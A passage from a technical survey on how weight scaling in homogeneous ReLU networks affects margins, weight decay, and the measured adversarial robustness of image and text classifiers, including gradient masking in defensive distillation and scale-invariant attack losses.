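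The calculation doesn't support a conclusion that strong. In a bias-free network, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles the outputs and changes nothing else. The factor of 1.04 shows only that slightly larger weights can give a deep network larger outputs, not that they can give it a more complicated decision boundary.

Their replacement penalty has two terms, and layer rescaling changes neither of them. The first, the weight energy, is the product ‖W₁‖²·…·‖W_L‖². The second adds up the absolute values of each layer's weights after dividing the layer by its norm, which favours sparse layers. (The invariance holds for whole layers only. Take two neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all 1. Rescaling one of them by 2 raises ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ from 2 to 2.5.)

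The product of the layer norms is linked to robustness through the input gradient, which measures how fast an output changes with the input. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues showed that the gradient's length is at most a constant times this product. As with the Lipschitz constant, a smaller product improves robustness only if the training loss keeps the output margins from shrinking as fast.

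They tested the penalty on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which here takes ten smaller steps. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent under ordinary training, first with weight decay and then with the new penalty. The PGD columns are labelled with the largest change allowed to any pixel.

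| Network | Clean images | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.98 → 97.66 | – | 87.68 → 90.09 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 98.73 → 98.83 | – | 92.22 → 93.85 |
| VGG16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 90.72 → 91.06 | 27.67 → 28.57 | 13.13 → 16.23 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 92.22 → 92.45 | 21.25 → 16.71 | 2.03 → 3.03 |

The MNIST figures are means over five starting points, and the CIFAR-10 figures come from the median of three runs. Most changes are improvements, but the residual network did worse under the weaker PGD attack. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images, gave more consistent gains. With it, the residual network's accuracy under PGD at 0.03 rose from 41.01% to 44.15%.

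It is hard to say how much of this is due to the invariance. The weight decay strength was 0.0001 throughout, while the new penalty had its own settings for each network. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues gave the last layer a smaller exponent in the product, which breaks the invariance between that layer and the others. When they tried the two terms separately on a modified residual network, the weight energy helped against the one-step attack and the sparsity term helped against PGD. The sparsity term depends only on the direction of each layer's weights, so it would favour sparse layers whatever their scale.

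### What weight decay measures once the layers are balanced

One reply to the objection is that training can't stop at an unbalanced network if it really minimizes the loss plus weight decay, because the same rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state this in *PathProx* as the Neural Balance Theorem: among networks that represent the same function, one with the smallest sum of squared weights has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm at every homogeneous neuron. The theorem also covers convolutional networks, with channels in place of neurons.

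At such a minimum, the penalty on a neuron is proportional to ‖w‖‖v‖, which no rescaling can change. This product also bounds the neuron's Lipschitz constant, since ReLU never increases distances. So for a two-layer network at a minimum, weight decay penalizes the sum of these bounds, and this sum limits how steep the function can be. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) shows that, for suitable losses that have a minimizer, as the penalty vanishes, the solutions with weight decay can only approach parameter vectors of the smallest norm among those with the lowest loss.

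The weight energy term is closer to weight decay than the 2020 argument suggests. Its gradient at layer l is 2W_l times the product of the other layers' squared norms. When all the layers have equal norms, that product is the same for every layer, so the gradient is the weight decay gradient times a constant. A network with equal layer norms that is a stationary point of the loss plus weight energy is therefore also a stationary point of the loss plus weight decay of some other strength. If an experiment compares weight energy with only one weight decay setting, it can't show whether a difference in results comes from the form of the penalty or from its strength.

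The reply depends on training getting near a minimum. Under gradient flow without a penalty, the layers needn't get any closer to balance. The loss doesn't change under rescaling, so w·∇_wℒ = v·∂ℒ/∂v, which means ‖w‖² and v² grow at the same rate and their difference stays constant. A penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² shrinks the difference in proportion to e^(−2λt). For λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, it halves about every 35,000 steps of plain gradient descent (momentum shortens this). A short run that starts badly unbalanced will therefore end unbalanced, and its sum of squares will still partly measure imbalance.

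Experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training can stop well short of the minimum. They replaced the squared norms with the products ‖w‖‖v‖, which gives an objective with equivalent solutions, and used an algorithm that sets small neurons to exactly zero. On CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient descent with weight decay left every unit of a VGG19 network active, while the new algorithm left about 48% active in the layers it treated. Test accuracy was 90.41% with weight decay and 90.79% with the new algorithm. On corrupted images, it was 60.78% and 60.71%, respectively. Yang and colleagues describe their solutions as more robust because the Lipschitz constants are smaller, but this doesn't follow without comparing the output margins.

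### Path norms

Another solution is to measure a network by a quantity that rescaling doesn't change. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and define the path norm as a norm of the list of products. Every path through a hidden neuron uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors c and 1/c cancel. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but a single forward pass is enough to compute the norm. *Path-SGD* also shows that for a network of depth d, the path norm is the d-th power of the smallest value that rescaling can give to the largest incoming norm of any neuron.

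*Hidden Synergy* (2024) uses the 1-path-norm, the version that adds up absolute values, because it bounds the Lipschitz constant. In a two-layer network with one output and the biases left out, if no input coordinate changes by more than ε, neuron k changes the output by at most |vₖ|‖wₖ‖₁ε, where ‖wₖ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. Summing over the neurons shows that the output changes by at most ε times the 1-path-norm. The absolute value of the output divided by the 1-path-norm is therefore a certified radius in the maximum norm.

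For the example neuron, the path from the input has weight 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the certificate at x = 2 is 8/2.4 = 10/3, which is the exact distance. Rescaling between layers changes neither 8 nor 2.4, and scaling all the parameters multiplies both by the same factor, so the certificate stays the same in either case. The path norm alone changes when all the parameters are scaled, since multiplying them by 10 multiplies it by 100.

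Rescaling does affect later training. When it doubles a neuron's incoming weights, their gradient halves, so a step is a quarter as large relative to the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues tested the effect on four image datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. They drew balanced starting weights, then unbalanced them by picking a hidden neuron at random 2,000 times and rescaling it each time by a random factor, typically around ten. Both starts gave the same function, with the same robustness. Stochastic gradient descent did far worse from the unbalanced start, often so badly that its error curves went off the plot. Path-SGD, which divides each weight's step by a factor computed from the paths through it, produced identical curves from both starts.

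### Removing the redundant scales

*G-SGD* (2018) removes the redundant scales by optimizing in a space that rescaling leaves unchanged. Two papers from 2026 keep the ordinary weights and make smaller changes to training. In one of them, *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) rescale the neurons once, before training starts, choosing the factors so that a gradient step on the weights acts as nearly as possible like a gradient step on the path products. The rescaling takes at most about as long as one pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes, and a convolutional network reached a best ordinary test accuracy of 80%, against 77% without the rescaling. The rescaling doesn't change the starting network's robustness, so any effect on robustness would have to come from how it changes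 the training that follows.

Terin instead adds a penalty during training, the average over hidden neurons of (log‖w‖ − log‖v‖)², with the biases left out of ‖w‖. The penalty is zero when the norms match, and unlike weight decay it doesn't penalize a large product ‖w‖‖v‖. The tests used one small problem, fitting a noisy curve of one variable with 20 hidden neurons. A weak penalty made no clear difference to the validation error (0.5156 against 0.5169, with standard deviations around 0.004), and a strong one raised it to 0.63. At the highest learning rate, the penalty stabilized training that was otherwise unstable, but the stable runs had a larger error (0.568 against 0.521). The task was regression, so the experiments didn't test whether an attacker could change a predicted class.

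## What does change with the weight norm: loss, confidence and attack results

Scaling the weights of a homogeneous network leaves every robustness radius unchanged, but it changes the training loss, the confidence of the predictions, the gradients that attacks follow and the Lipschitz constant, because these all depend on the scale of the outputs. Many robustness tests rely on these quantities, so a network can appear much more robust in a test even though its decision boundary hasn't moved.

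### Quantities that depend on the scale

If a two-class network of order L = 3 has an output margin of 2 on an image, multiplying the weights by 4 multiplies the margin by 4³ = 64, from 2 to 128. In the table, q is the margin, K is the Lipschitz constant, G is the length of the output's gradient with respect to the image, and r is the robustness radius, all at the original scale.

| Weights multiplied by | Margin q | Logistic loss | Confidence in the correct class | Input gradient of the loss | Lipschitz constant | Radius |
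|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.576 | 0.562 | 0.055G | K/8 | r |
| 1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.881 | 0.119G | K | r |
| 2 | 16 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷G | 8K | r |
| 4 | 128 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 1 − 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁴G | 64K | r |

The confidence is the probability 1/(1 + e^(−q)) that the network assigns to the correct label. With several classes, the softmax function converts the outputs z, called logits, into probabilities pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/Σⱼe^(zⱼ). The matching loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class.

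An attacker can use the input gradient of the loss to find the small change to the image that raises the loss fastest. The gradient's length is the steepness of the loss, 1/(1 + e^q), where q is the margin, times the steepness of the output. Scaling the weights by α multiplies the output's steepness by α³ here. But at a correctly classified image, increasing α also increases the margin, and the steepness of the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. So the gradient grows at first and then shrinks toward zero.

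Calibration also depends on the scale of the weights. A calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 80%. Scaling up the weights raises the confidences without changing the accuracy. Practitioners often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides the logits of a trained network by a temperature T. In a homogeneous network this is the same as multiplying the weights by T^(−1/L), so for L = 3 a temperature of 64 undoes a fourfold increase in the weights.

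*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies temperature scaling to guard models, which screen text for unsafe content. A guard model is robust in this sense if its label stays the same when someone paraphrases the text. Temperature scaling can't change whether a paraphrase flips the label if the decision threshold is a probability of 0.5, but it can at a threshold such as 0.9, which corresponds to a nonzero logit.

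The worst-case loss, which adversarial training tries to minimize, is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation of size ε or less. It depends on the weight norm. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and the input (2, 1), the output is 10 and the radius is 2. At ε = 1 an attacker can lower the output to 5, which gives a loss of 0.0067. At ε = 3 the output can fall to −5, which gives a loss of 5.007. Multiplying the weights by ten changes these losses to about 2 × 10⁻²² and 50. The larger weights therefore look much safer at ε = 1 and much worse at ε = 3, although the classifier makes the same predictions. Scaling does not change whether the worst-case loss exceeds log 2, the loss at a margin of zero, because that depends only on whether an allowed perturbation can flip the prediction.

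### When the gradient becomes zero

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and similar attacks take repeated steps along the input gradient of the loss. When the perturbation limit applies to each pixel, they usually use only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic an entry of 10⁻⁵⁴ would work as well as an entry of 1. But the smallest positive number in the 32-bit floating-point format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. At a margin of 128, the gradient's factor of e^(−128) is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁶, which the computer stores as zero. The attack then has no direction to follow and stays at its starting point, even if a tiny perturbation would flip the prediction.

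With 64-bit numbers, the same problem occurs at larger margins. Doubling the weights once more gives a margin of 1,024 and a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, which is smaller than the smallest positive 64-bit value, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Training can produce margins this large because the norm can grow without limit. Lyu and Li trained their digit network to a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ by raising the learning rate as the loss fell.

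Rounding can distort the gradient at much smaller margins. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities. With two classes, once the correct logit leads by about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and its entry in the gradient becomes zero. The other class's entry stays nonzero until the lead reaches about 87 to 103, depending on how the hardware treats very small numbers. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes the loss of precision when software subtracts nearly equal probabilities. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before it computes the softmax. This prevents overflow, which begins at a logit of about 88, but not underflow.

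Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this failure in undefended networks. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled-in mark, ResNet-20, a residual network, produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The smaller probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computed value was zero, and so was the whole gradient. For a similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was not zero.

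They then attacked the networks with an automatic version of PGD, using either the cross-entropy or the difference between the two logits as the loss. They measured robust accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by at most ε. The table gives the results for ResNet-20, in per cent, on 1,000 images of empty and filled bubbles.

| Training images | Attack loss | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
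|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear marks only | Logit difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |

The cross-entropy results can't be right. At ε = 255/255 the attacker may replace the image with any other image, so a classifier that uses both labels has a true robust accuracy of 0. True robust accuracy also can't rise with ε, since a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

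With two classes, the cross-entropy depends only on the logit difference and falls as that difference grows. In exact arithmetic, both attacks would therefore take the same steps from the same starting point, so the gap between their results comes from limited numerical precision.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known case of large logits being mistaken for robustness. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it to make networks harder to attack. A first network trains with its logits divided by a temperature T and then assigns probabilities to the training images. A second network trains on these probabilities, also at temperature T, and runs at T = 1 after training.

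Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. On one of the networks they tested, it also raised the average minimum number of input features an attacker had to change by about 800%. They attributed these gains to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. Gradients can shrink that much without the decision boundary moving. Once one class dominates, the softmax gradient shrinks by a factor of 10³⁰ when the largest logit's lead grows by about 69.

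In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reimplemented defensive distillation on handwritten digits with a temperature of T = 100. Training divides the logits by T, and the network compensates by making them about T times larger. They stay that large when T is set back to 1 for testing. The sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one, while test accuracy was similar, at 99.4% and 99.1% respectively.

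Robustness in this experiment means how many pixels an attacker must change to make the network predict a chosen wrong digit. Papernot and colleagues had used an attack that repeatedly picks the most useful pair of pixels, turns each fully on or off, and gives up after 112 pixels. It succeeded on 0.45% of attempts against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to follow the gradient of the softmax output, with the logits first divided by 100, to choose pixels by a simpler rule, and to change one pixel at a time. Against the distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner say this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

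Their explanation of why the old attack failed holds only if the attack used the softmax output. As first published, the attack used the gradients of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies those gradients by 100 too, so scale alone would not change which pixels the attack chose. According to Carlini and Wagner, the attack's designers told them that they had used the softmax output against distilled networks.

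In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence withstood two gradient-based attacks, the original one and the fast gradient sign method. A month later, Carlini and Wagner introduced three attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), each for a different measure of perturbation size. All three succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers can evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

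### Attack losses that ignore the scale

An attacker who knows the right temperature can divide the logits by it. Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that works without such adjustments. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they first demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 network by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

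Their remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. If z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ are the three largest logits, then

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

For logits of 7, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(7 − 4)/(7 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 64 gives −192/384, which is still −0.5. Because the loss is the same function of the image at every scale, its gradient is the same too. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss either, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image, so an attacker who raises it above zero has succeeded.

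With more than two classes, the direction of the cross-entropy gradient depends on the scale of the logits even in exact arithmetic, because the gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. For the logits 7, 4 and 1, the second class gets about 20 times the weight of the third. Dividing the logits by ten reduces this ratio to 1.35, so the attack pushes almost equally towards both wrong classes. Multiplying them by ten raises it to about 10¹³, so the attack in effect targets only the second class.

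A simpler alternative is the Carlini–Wagner loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. Scaling the logits multiplies this loss and its gradient by the same factor, so the gradient doesn't shrink exponentially. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still make the gradient vanish. Mahmood and colleagues had to use this loss because DLR needs a third logit and their networks have only two.

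Croce and Hein combined PGD attacks on the cross-entropy and DLR losses with two other attacks in an ensemble called AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. The network from their scaling experiment had 81.30% accuracy on clean images. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031, its accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under AutoAttack. For 48 of 49 defended networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points.

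Scale doesn't explain all of these reductions. For one of the networks, the DLR attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. A loss that doesn't depend on the scale can still have a misleading gradient for other reasons.

Logits can also be too small for an attack. The training method GAIRAT, which weights training images unequally, looked robust under ordinary PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplies its logits by a positive number before the softmax, which gives the attack a stronger gradient. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeats the test with factors from 0.1 to 100. Accuracy under PGD tended to fall as the factor rose, both for GAIRAT and for a related method. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack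 for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also reports that accuracy under PGD changes clearly when the logits are multiplied by factors from 10⁻³ to 10³.

If logits can be too large or too small, there should be a best scale in between. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, calculate this scale before every attack step. They divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiply them by the number t that maximizes the main term of the gradient. With two classes, the best t satisfies t = 1 + e^(−t), so it is about 1.28. An earlier version of the method fixed t at 1, which with two classes gives a gradient only about 3% below the maximum.

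Yu and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD with 100 steps. Their CIFAR-10 tests, which limited the change to each pixel to 8/255, included the network from Croce and Hein's scaling experiment. Its accuracy was 79.12% under the cross-entropy attack, 40.15% with t fixed at 1 and 40.12% with the calculated t. The plain Carlini–Wagner loss did just as well, at 40.07%. On the other 14 networks in that group, the new loss gave a measured accuracy 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points lower than the cross-entropy did. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller floating-point errors, but the experiments can't establish this because rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class.

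### Miscalibration and apparent robustness

The same effect occurs in text classifiers, where an attacker replaces words or characters. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and then changed only its temperature. They measured robustness as the model's accuracy on the altered texts each attack found. The table shows their results in per cent for one word-level and one character-level attack.

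| Model | Original texts | Word-level attack | Character-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Same model, made overconfident | 88.96 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Overconfident model, attacker recalibrates | 88.96 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| Same model, made underconfident | 88.96 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Underconfident model, attacker searches for a temperature | 88.96 | 20.86 | 21.98 |

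All five rows describe the same classifier. The extreme temperatures leave so little variation in the confidence that an attacker can't tell which changes to the text bring it closer to the boundary. The attacker can get around this by choosing a temperature that makes the confidences informative again, searching for altered texts on that version of the model, and then using them against the original. Calibrating on clean examples was enough for the overconfident model. For the underconfident one, Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which attacks worked best.

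Developers can produce this illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that normalizes gradients during training and found that it made the model extremely confident. The model's accuracy under the word-level attack fell from 61.07% to 23.08% after recalibration. They recommend that every robustness evaluation include temperature scaling at test time.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) deliberately varies the scale of the logits to protect a model whose attackers see only its confidence scores. It multiplies the logits by a new random positive number at every query, so the scores vary even when the input doesn't. This misleads an attacker who estimates gradients from the scores. The defence reduces the success of such attacks, but it removes no adversarial examples, because multiplying the logits by a positive number never changes the predicted class. It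 would therefore have no effect on an attacker who uses only the predicted class.

Changing the temperature during training can change the direction of the weights as well as their norm. Raina and colleagues trained the film-review model at T = 200 and recalibrated it before each attack. Its accuracy under the word-level attack was 31.49%, compared with 21.36% for a model trained in the same way at T = 1, while accuracy on the original texts fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. Because the model was recalibrated, the overall scale of the logits probably doesn't explain this gain, although a stronger attack might still reduce it. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" for image classifiers trained at high temperatures. This claim is about gradient-based attacks, which large logits can disable, so it should also be tested with recalibration.

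## The normalized margin and what a preference for small weights means

Rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network can give the same classifier any positive norm. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that a norm is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs. So when researchers say, as they often do, that training tends to find solutions with small weights, the claim can't refer to the norm alone for these networks.

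The norm of the weights becomes informative once a constraint fixes the output scale. Suppose every training example must have an output margin of at least 1. The weights can then shrink only until the smallest margin reaches 1. Some directions need a larger norm than others to meet this requirement, so a preference for small weights favors the directions that need a smaller norm.

### The normalized margin

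Another way to deal with the scale is to divide it out. Let q_min(θ) be the smallest output margin on the training set. Multiplying θ by α multiplies both q_min(θ) and ‖θ‖^L by α^L, so the ratio

γ(θ) = q_min(θ)/‖θ‖^L = q_min(θ/‖θ‖)

depends only on the direction of θ. Lyu and Li call it the normalized margin.

The two-neuron network from earlier has order 1, so its normalized margin is its smaller margin on the training points −1 and +1, divided by the norm of its parameter vector. This is 1/1 = 1 at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and 10/10 = 1 at ten times that vector. At (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1) it is 1/1.58, about 0.63, and it stays the same at every scale. The normalized margin can't exceed 1 in any direction. The margin at +1 is at most √2 times the length of (w₁, b₁), and the margin at −1 is at most √2 times the length of (w₂, b₂). For a unit vector θ, the squares of these two lengths add up to 1,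 so the shorter length is at most 1/√2 and the smaller margin is at most 1.

Normalized margins of different architectures are not comparable. In a bias-free ReLU network with L layers, the output is at most ‖x‖ times the product of the layer norms, and for a given ‖θ‖ that product is largest when all the layers have equal norms. The normalized margin therefore can't exceed ‖x‖·L^(−L/2). For inputs with ‖x‖ = 1, this bound is 0.5 with two layers, 0.0625 with four and about 10⁻⁸ with fourteen. A tiny normalized margin in a deep network may therefore be close to the largest possible value.

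The normalized margin also changes when scale moves between layers. For the single neuron with (w, b, v) = (0.6, 0.8, 4) and output 8 at x = 2, it is 8/17 = 0.47. Balancing the neuron raises it to 8/8 = 1, while the most unbalanced version in the earlier table has a normalized margin of about 0.0008, although all three compute the same function. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that the Euclidean norm no longer works as a normalization for multi-layer ReLU networks. This objection applies to a given network, but it matters less for the largest normalized margin over all directions, since a network that attains this maximum is already balanced. Lyu and Li also give a version that divides by the product of the layer norms instead of ‖θ‖^L. For the example neuron, it is 8/(1 × 4) = 2 however the scale is divided between the layers.

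### Smallest norm and largest margin

The max-margin problem is to minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to an output margin of at least 1 on every training example. Lyu and Li prove by rescaling that its solutions point in exactly the directions with the largest normalized margin.

Take any θ that classifies the whole training set correctly, so that q_min(θ) > 0. The vector αθ has a smallest margin of α^L q_min(θ), so it meets the constraint exactly when α ≥ q_min(θ)^(−1/L). The smallest allowed α gives the smallest norm in this direction, and the objective there is

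½‖θ‖²·q_min(θ)^(−2/L) = ½γ(θ)^(−2/L).

This expression falls as γ(θ) rises, so minimizing it over all directions means maximizing the normalized margin. If the largest normalized margin is γ, the optimal value of the problem is ½γ^(−2/L). The same argument works if any other norm replaces the Euclidean one throughout, as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* notes.

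In the two-neuron network, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −1, 1) both have a smallest margin of 1. Their objectives are 0.5 and 1.25, which match ½·1⁻² and ½·0.632⁻². The required margin of 1 is a convention, because requiring at least 5 would multiply all the norms by 5^(1/L) without changing the ranking of directions.

The exponent matters when comparing the norms of deep networks. With order 1, a direction with twice the normalized margin needs half the norm to reach the same output margin. With order 14, it needs only about 5% less, because 2^(−1/14) is about 0.95. So two deep networks rescaled to the same output margin can have nearly equal norms but very different normalized margins.

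The equivalence applies to the best solution of the problem, but for deep networks the problem isn't convex, so training may end elsewhere. Without any penalty, the known guarantee for gradient flow is that it converges in direction to a KKT point, which satisfies the problem's first-order conditions. Vardi points out that such a point may not even be a local optimum.

### Weight decay with one training example

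Weight decay explicitly favors small weights, and its effect depends on whether the loss already fixes the output scale. In regression with a squared loss, the targets fix that scale. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* proves that, for losses that have a minimizer, the penalized solutions stay bounded as the penalty vanishes. The exponential and logistic losses have no minimizer on data that the network can separate, because larger outputs always lower the loss further, so the penalty determines how large the outputs grow.

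Consider a network of order 2, a single training example, the exponential loss and the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². Hold the direction fixed, with normalized margin γ, and write s for ‖θ‖². The output margin is γs, so the quantity to minimize is

e^(−γs) + (λ/2)s.

Its derivative, −γe^(−γs) + λ/2, is zero when e^(−γs) = λ/(2γ). Taking logarithms gives

‖θ‖² = s = ln(2γ/λ)/γ.

This holds for λ < 2γ. With a stronger penalty, the best norm is zero. For γ = 0.5, the squared norm is ln(100)/0.5, about 9.2, at λ = 0.01, and ln(1000)/0.5, about 13.8, at λ = 0.001. The output margins are 4.6 and 6.9. Both solutions have the same direction, so they are the same classifier, and their norms differ only because of the choice of λ.

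For a direction with normalized margin γ, the objective at the optimal s is (λ/2γ)(1 + ln(2γ/λ)), which falls as γ rises. At λ = 0.01, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowers this value from 0.056 to 0.031 and the squared norm from 9.2 to 5.3. A direction with a larger normalized margin reaches a low loss with smaller weights, and in this sense weight decay favours large margins.

Even at a fixed λ, a direction with a larger margin can end with a larger norm. At λ = 0.01, a direction with γ = 0.01 ends at a squared norm of 69, while one with γ = 0.006 ends at 30. The second network has smaller weights because the penalty stops their growth before the network fits the example well. Its loss is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for the first.

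### How λ changes the direction when there are several examples

The gradient of the penalty is λθ, which points along θ, so weight decay never turns the parameter vector by itself. It affects the direction through the scale of the outputs. At a minimum with several examples and the exponential loss summed over them,

λθ = e^(−q₁)∇q₁ + … + e^(−q_N)∇q_N,

where qₙ is the output margin of example n. When the outputs are small, all the examples have nearly equal weight in this sum. When the outputs are large, the examples with the smallest margins dominate. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses such equations to infer whether an example was in a network's training set, points out that they have the same structure as the stationarity condition of the max-margin problem. In that problem, only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can have a nonzero weight.

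A linear classifier without bias, f(x) = w·x, shows the effect. Its normalized margin equals the smallest Euclidean robustness radius on the training set. Let the training set be (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, −2) with label −1. The output margins are w₁ and 2w₂, and the equation above splits into λw₁ = e^(−w₁) and λw₂ = 2e^(−2w₂). The following table gives the solutions for several values of λ.

| λ | ‖w‖ | Direction of w | Normalized margin = smallest radius | Average radius |
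|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | → 0 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.83 | (0.69, 0.73) | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 4.06 | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 6.16 | (0.85, 0.52) | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.0 | (0.87, 0.49) | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| → 0 | → ∞ | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Here the network with the smallest weights also has the smallest worst-case radius. Weakening the penalty enlarges the weights and nearly doubles the radius, from 0.45 to 0.89. The radius grows because the weights change direction, not because their norm increases.

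A stronger penalty can raise the average radius while it lowers the smallest one, because it lets the distant point push the boundary toward the near one. This may be relevant to the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which the average distortion rose with the weight decay.

The direction of the weights converges slowly as λ goes to 0. For logistic regression, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) splits the regularized solution into a part along the max-margin direction, which grows without bound, and a remainder, which tends to a fixed vector. In the example, the remainder's length tends to about 0.62, so the angular error shrinks roughly like 0.62/‖w‖, while ‖w‖ grows only logarithmically in 1/λ. At λ = 10⁻⁶ the direction is still 2.5 degrees away from its limit.

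### The limit of vanishing weight decay

In the table, the limit as λ → 0 is the max-margin direction. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that this holds for linear models on separable data whenever the loss C falls fast enough, in the sense that

C((1 − ε)t)/C(t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every ε > 0.

(The three also proved a counterpart for boosting, with the sum of absolute values as the norm: Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*.)

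Under this condition, the loss from a slightly smaller margin eventually becomes overwhelmingly larger than the loss from the larger margin. Suppose two directions have smallest margins of 0.5 and 0.4 on 1,000 examples. At norm t, the first has an exponential loss of at most 1,000e^(−0.5t), and the second has a loss of at least e^(−0.4t). Once t exceeds ln(1000)/0.1, about 69, the first direction must have the lower loss, however large the second's margins are on the other 999 examples.

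The loss 1/q fails the condition because the ratio stays at 1/(1 − ε). With this loss, the solution for the two training points above has direction (0.78, 0.62) at every λ, and its smallest radius never exceeds 0.78. The hinge loss, max{0, 1 − q}, which support vector machines use, satisfies a version of the condition for losses that reach zero. Because it reaches zero at a margin of 1, it fixes the output scale by itself. As λ goes to 0, the smallest margin tends to 1 and the norm stays finite.

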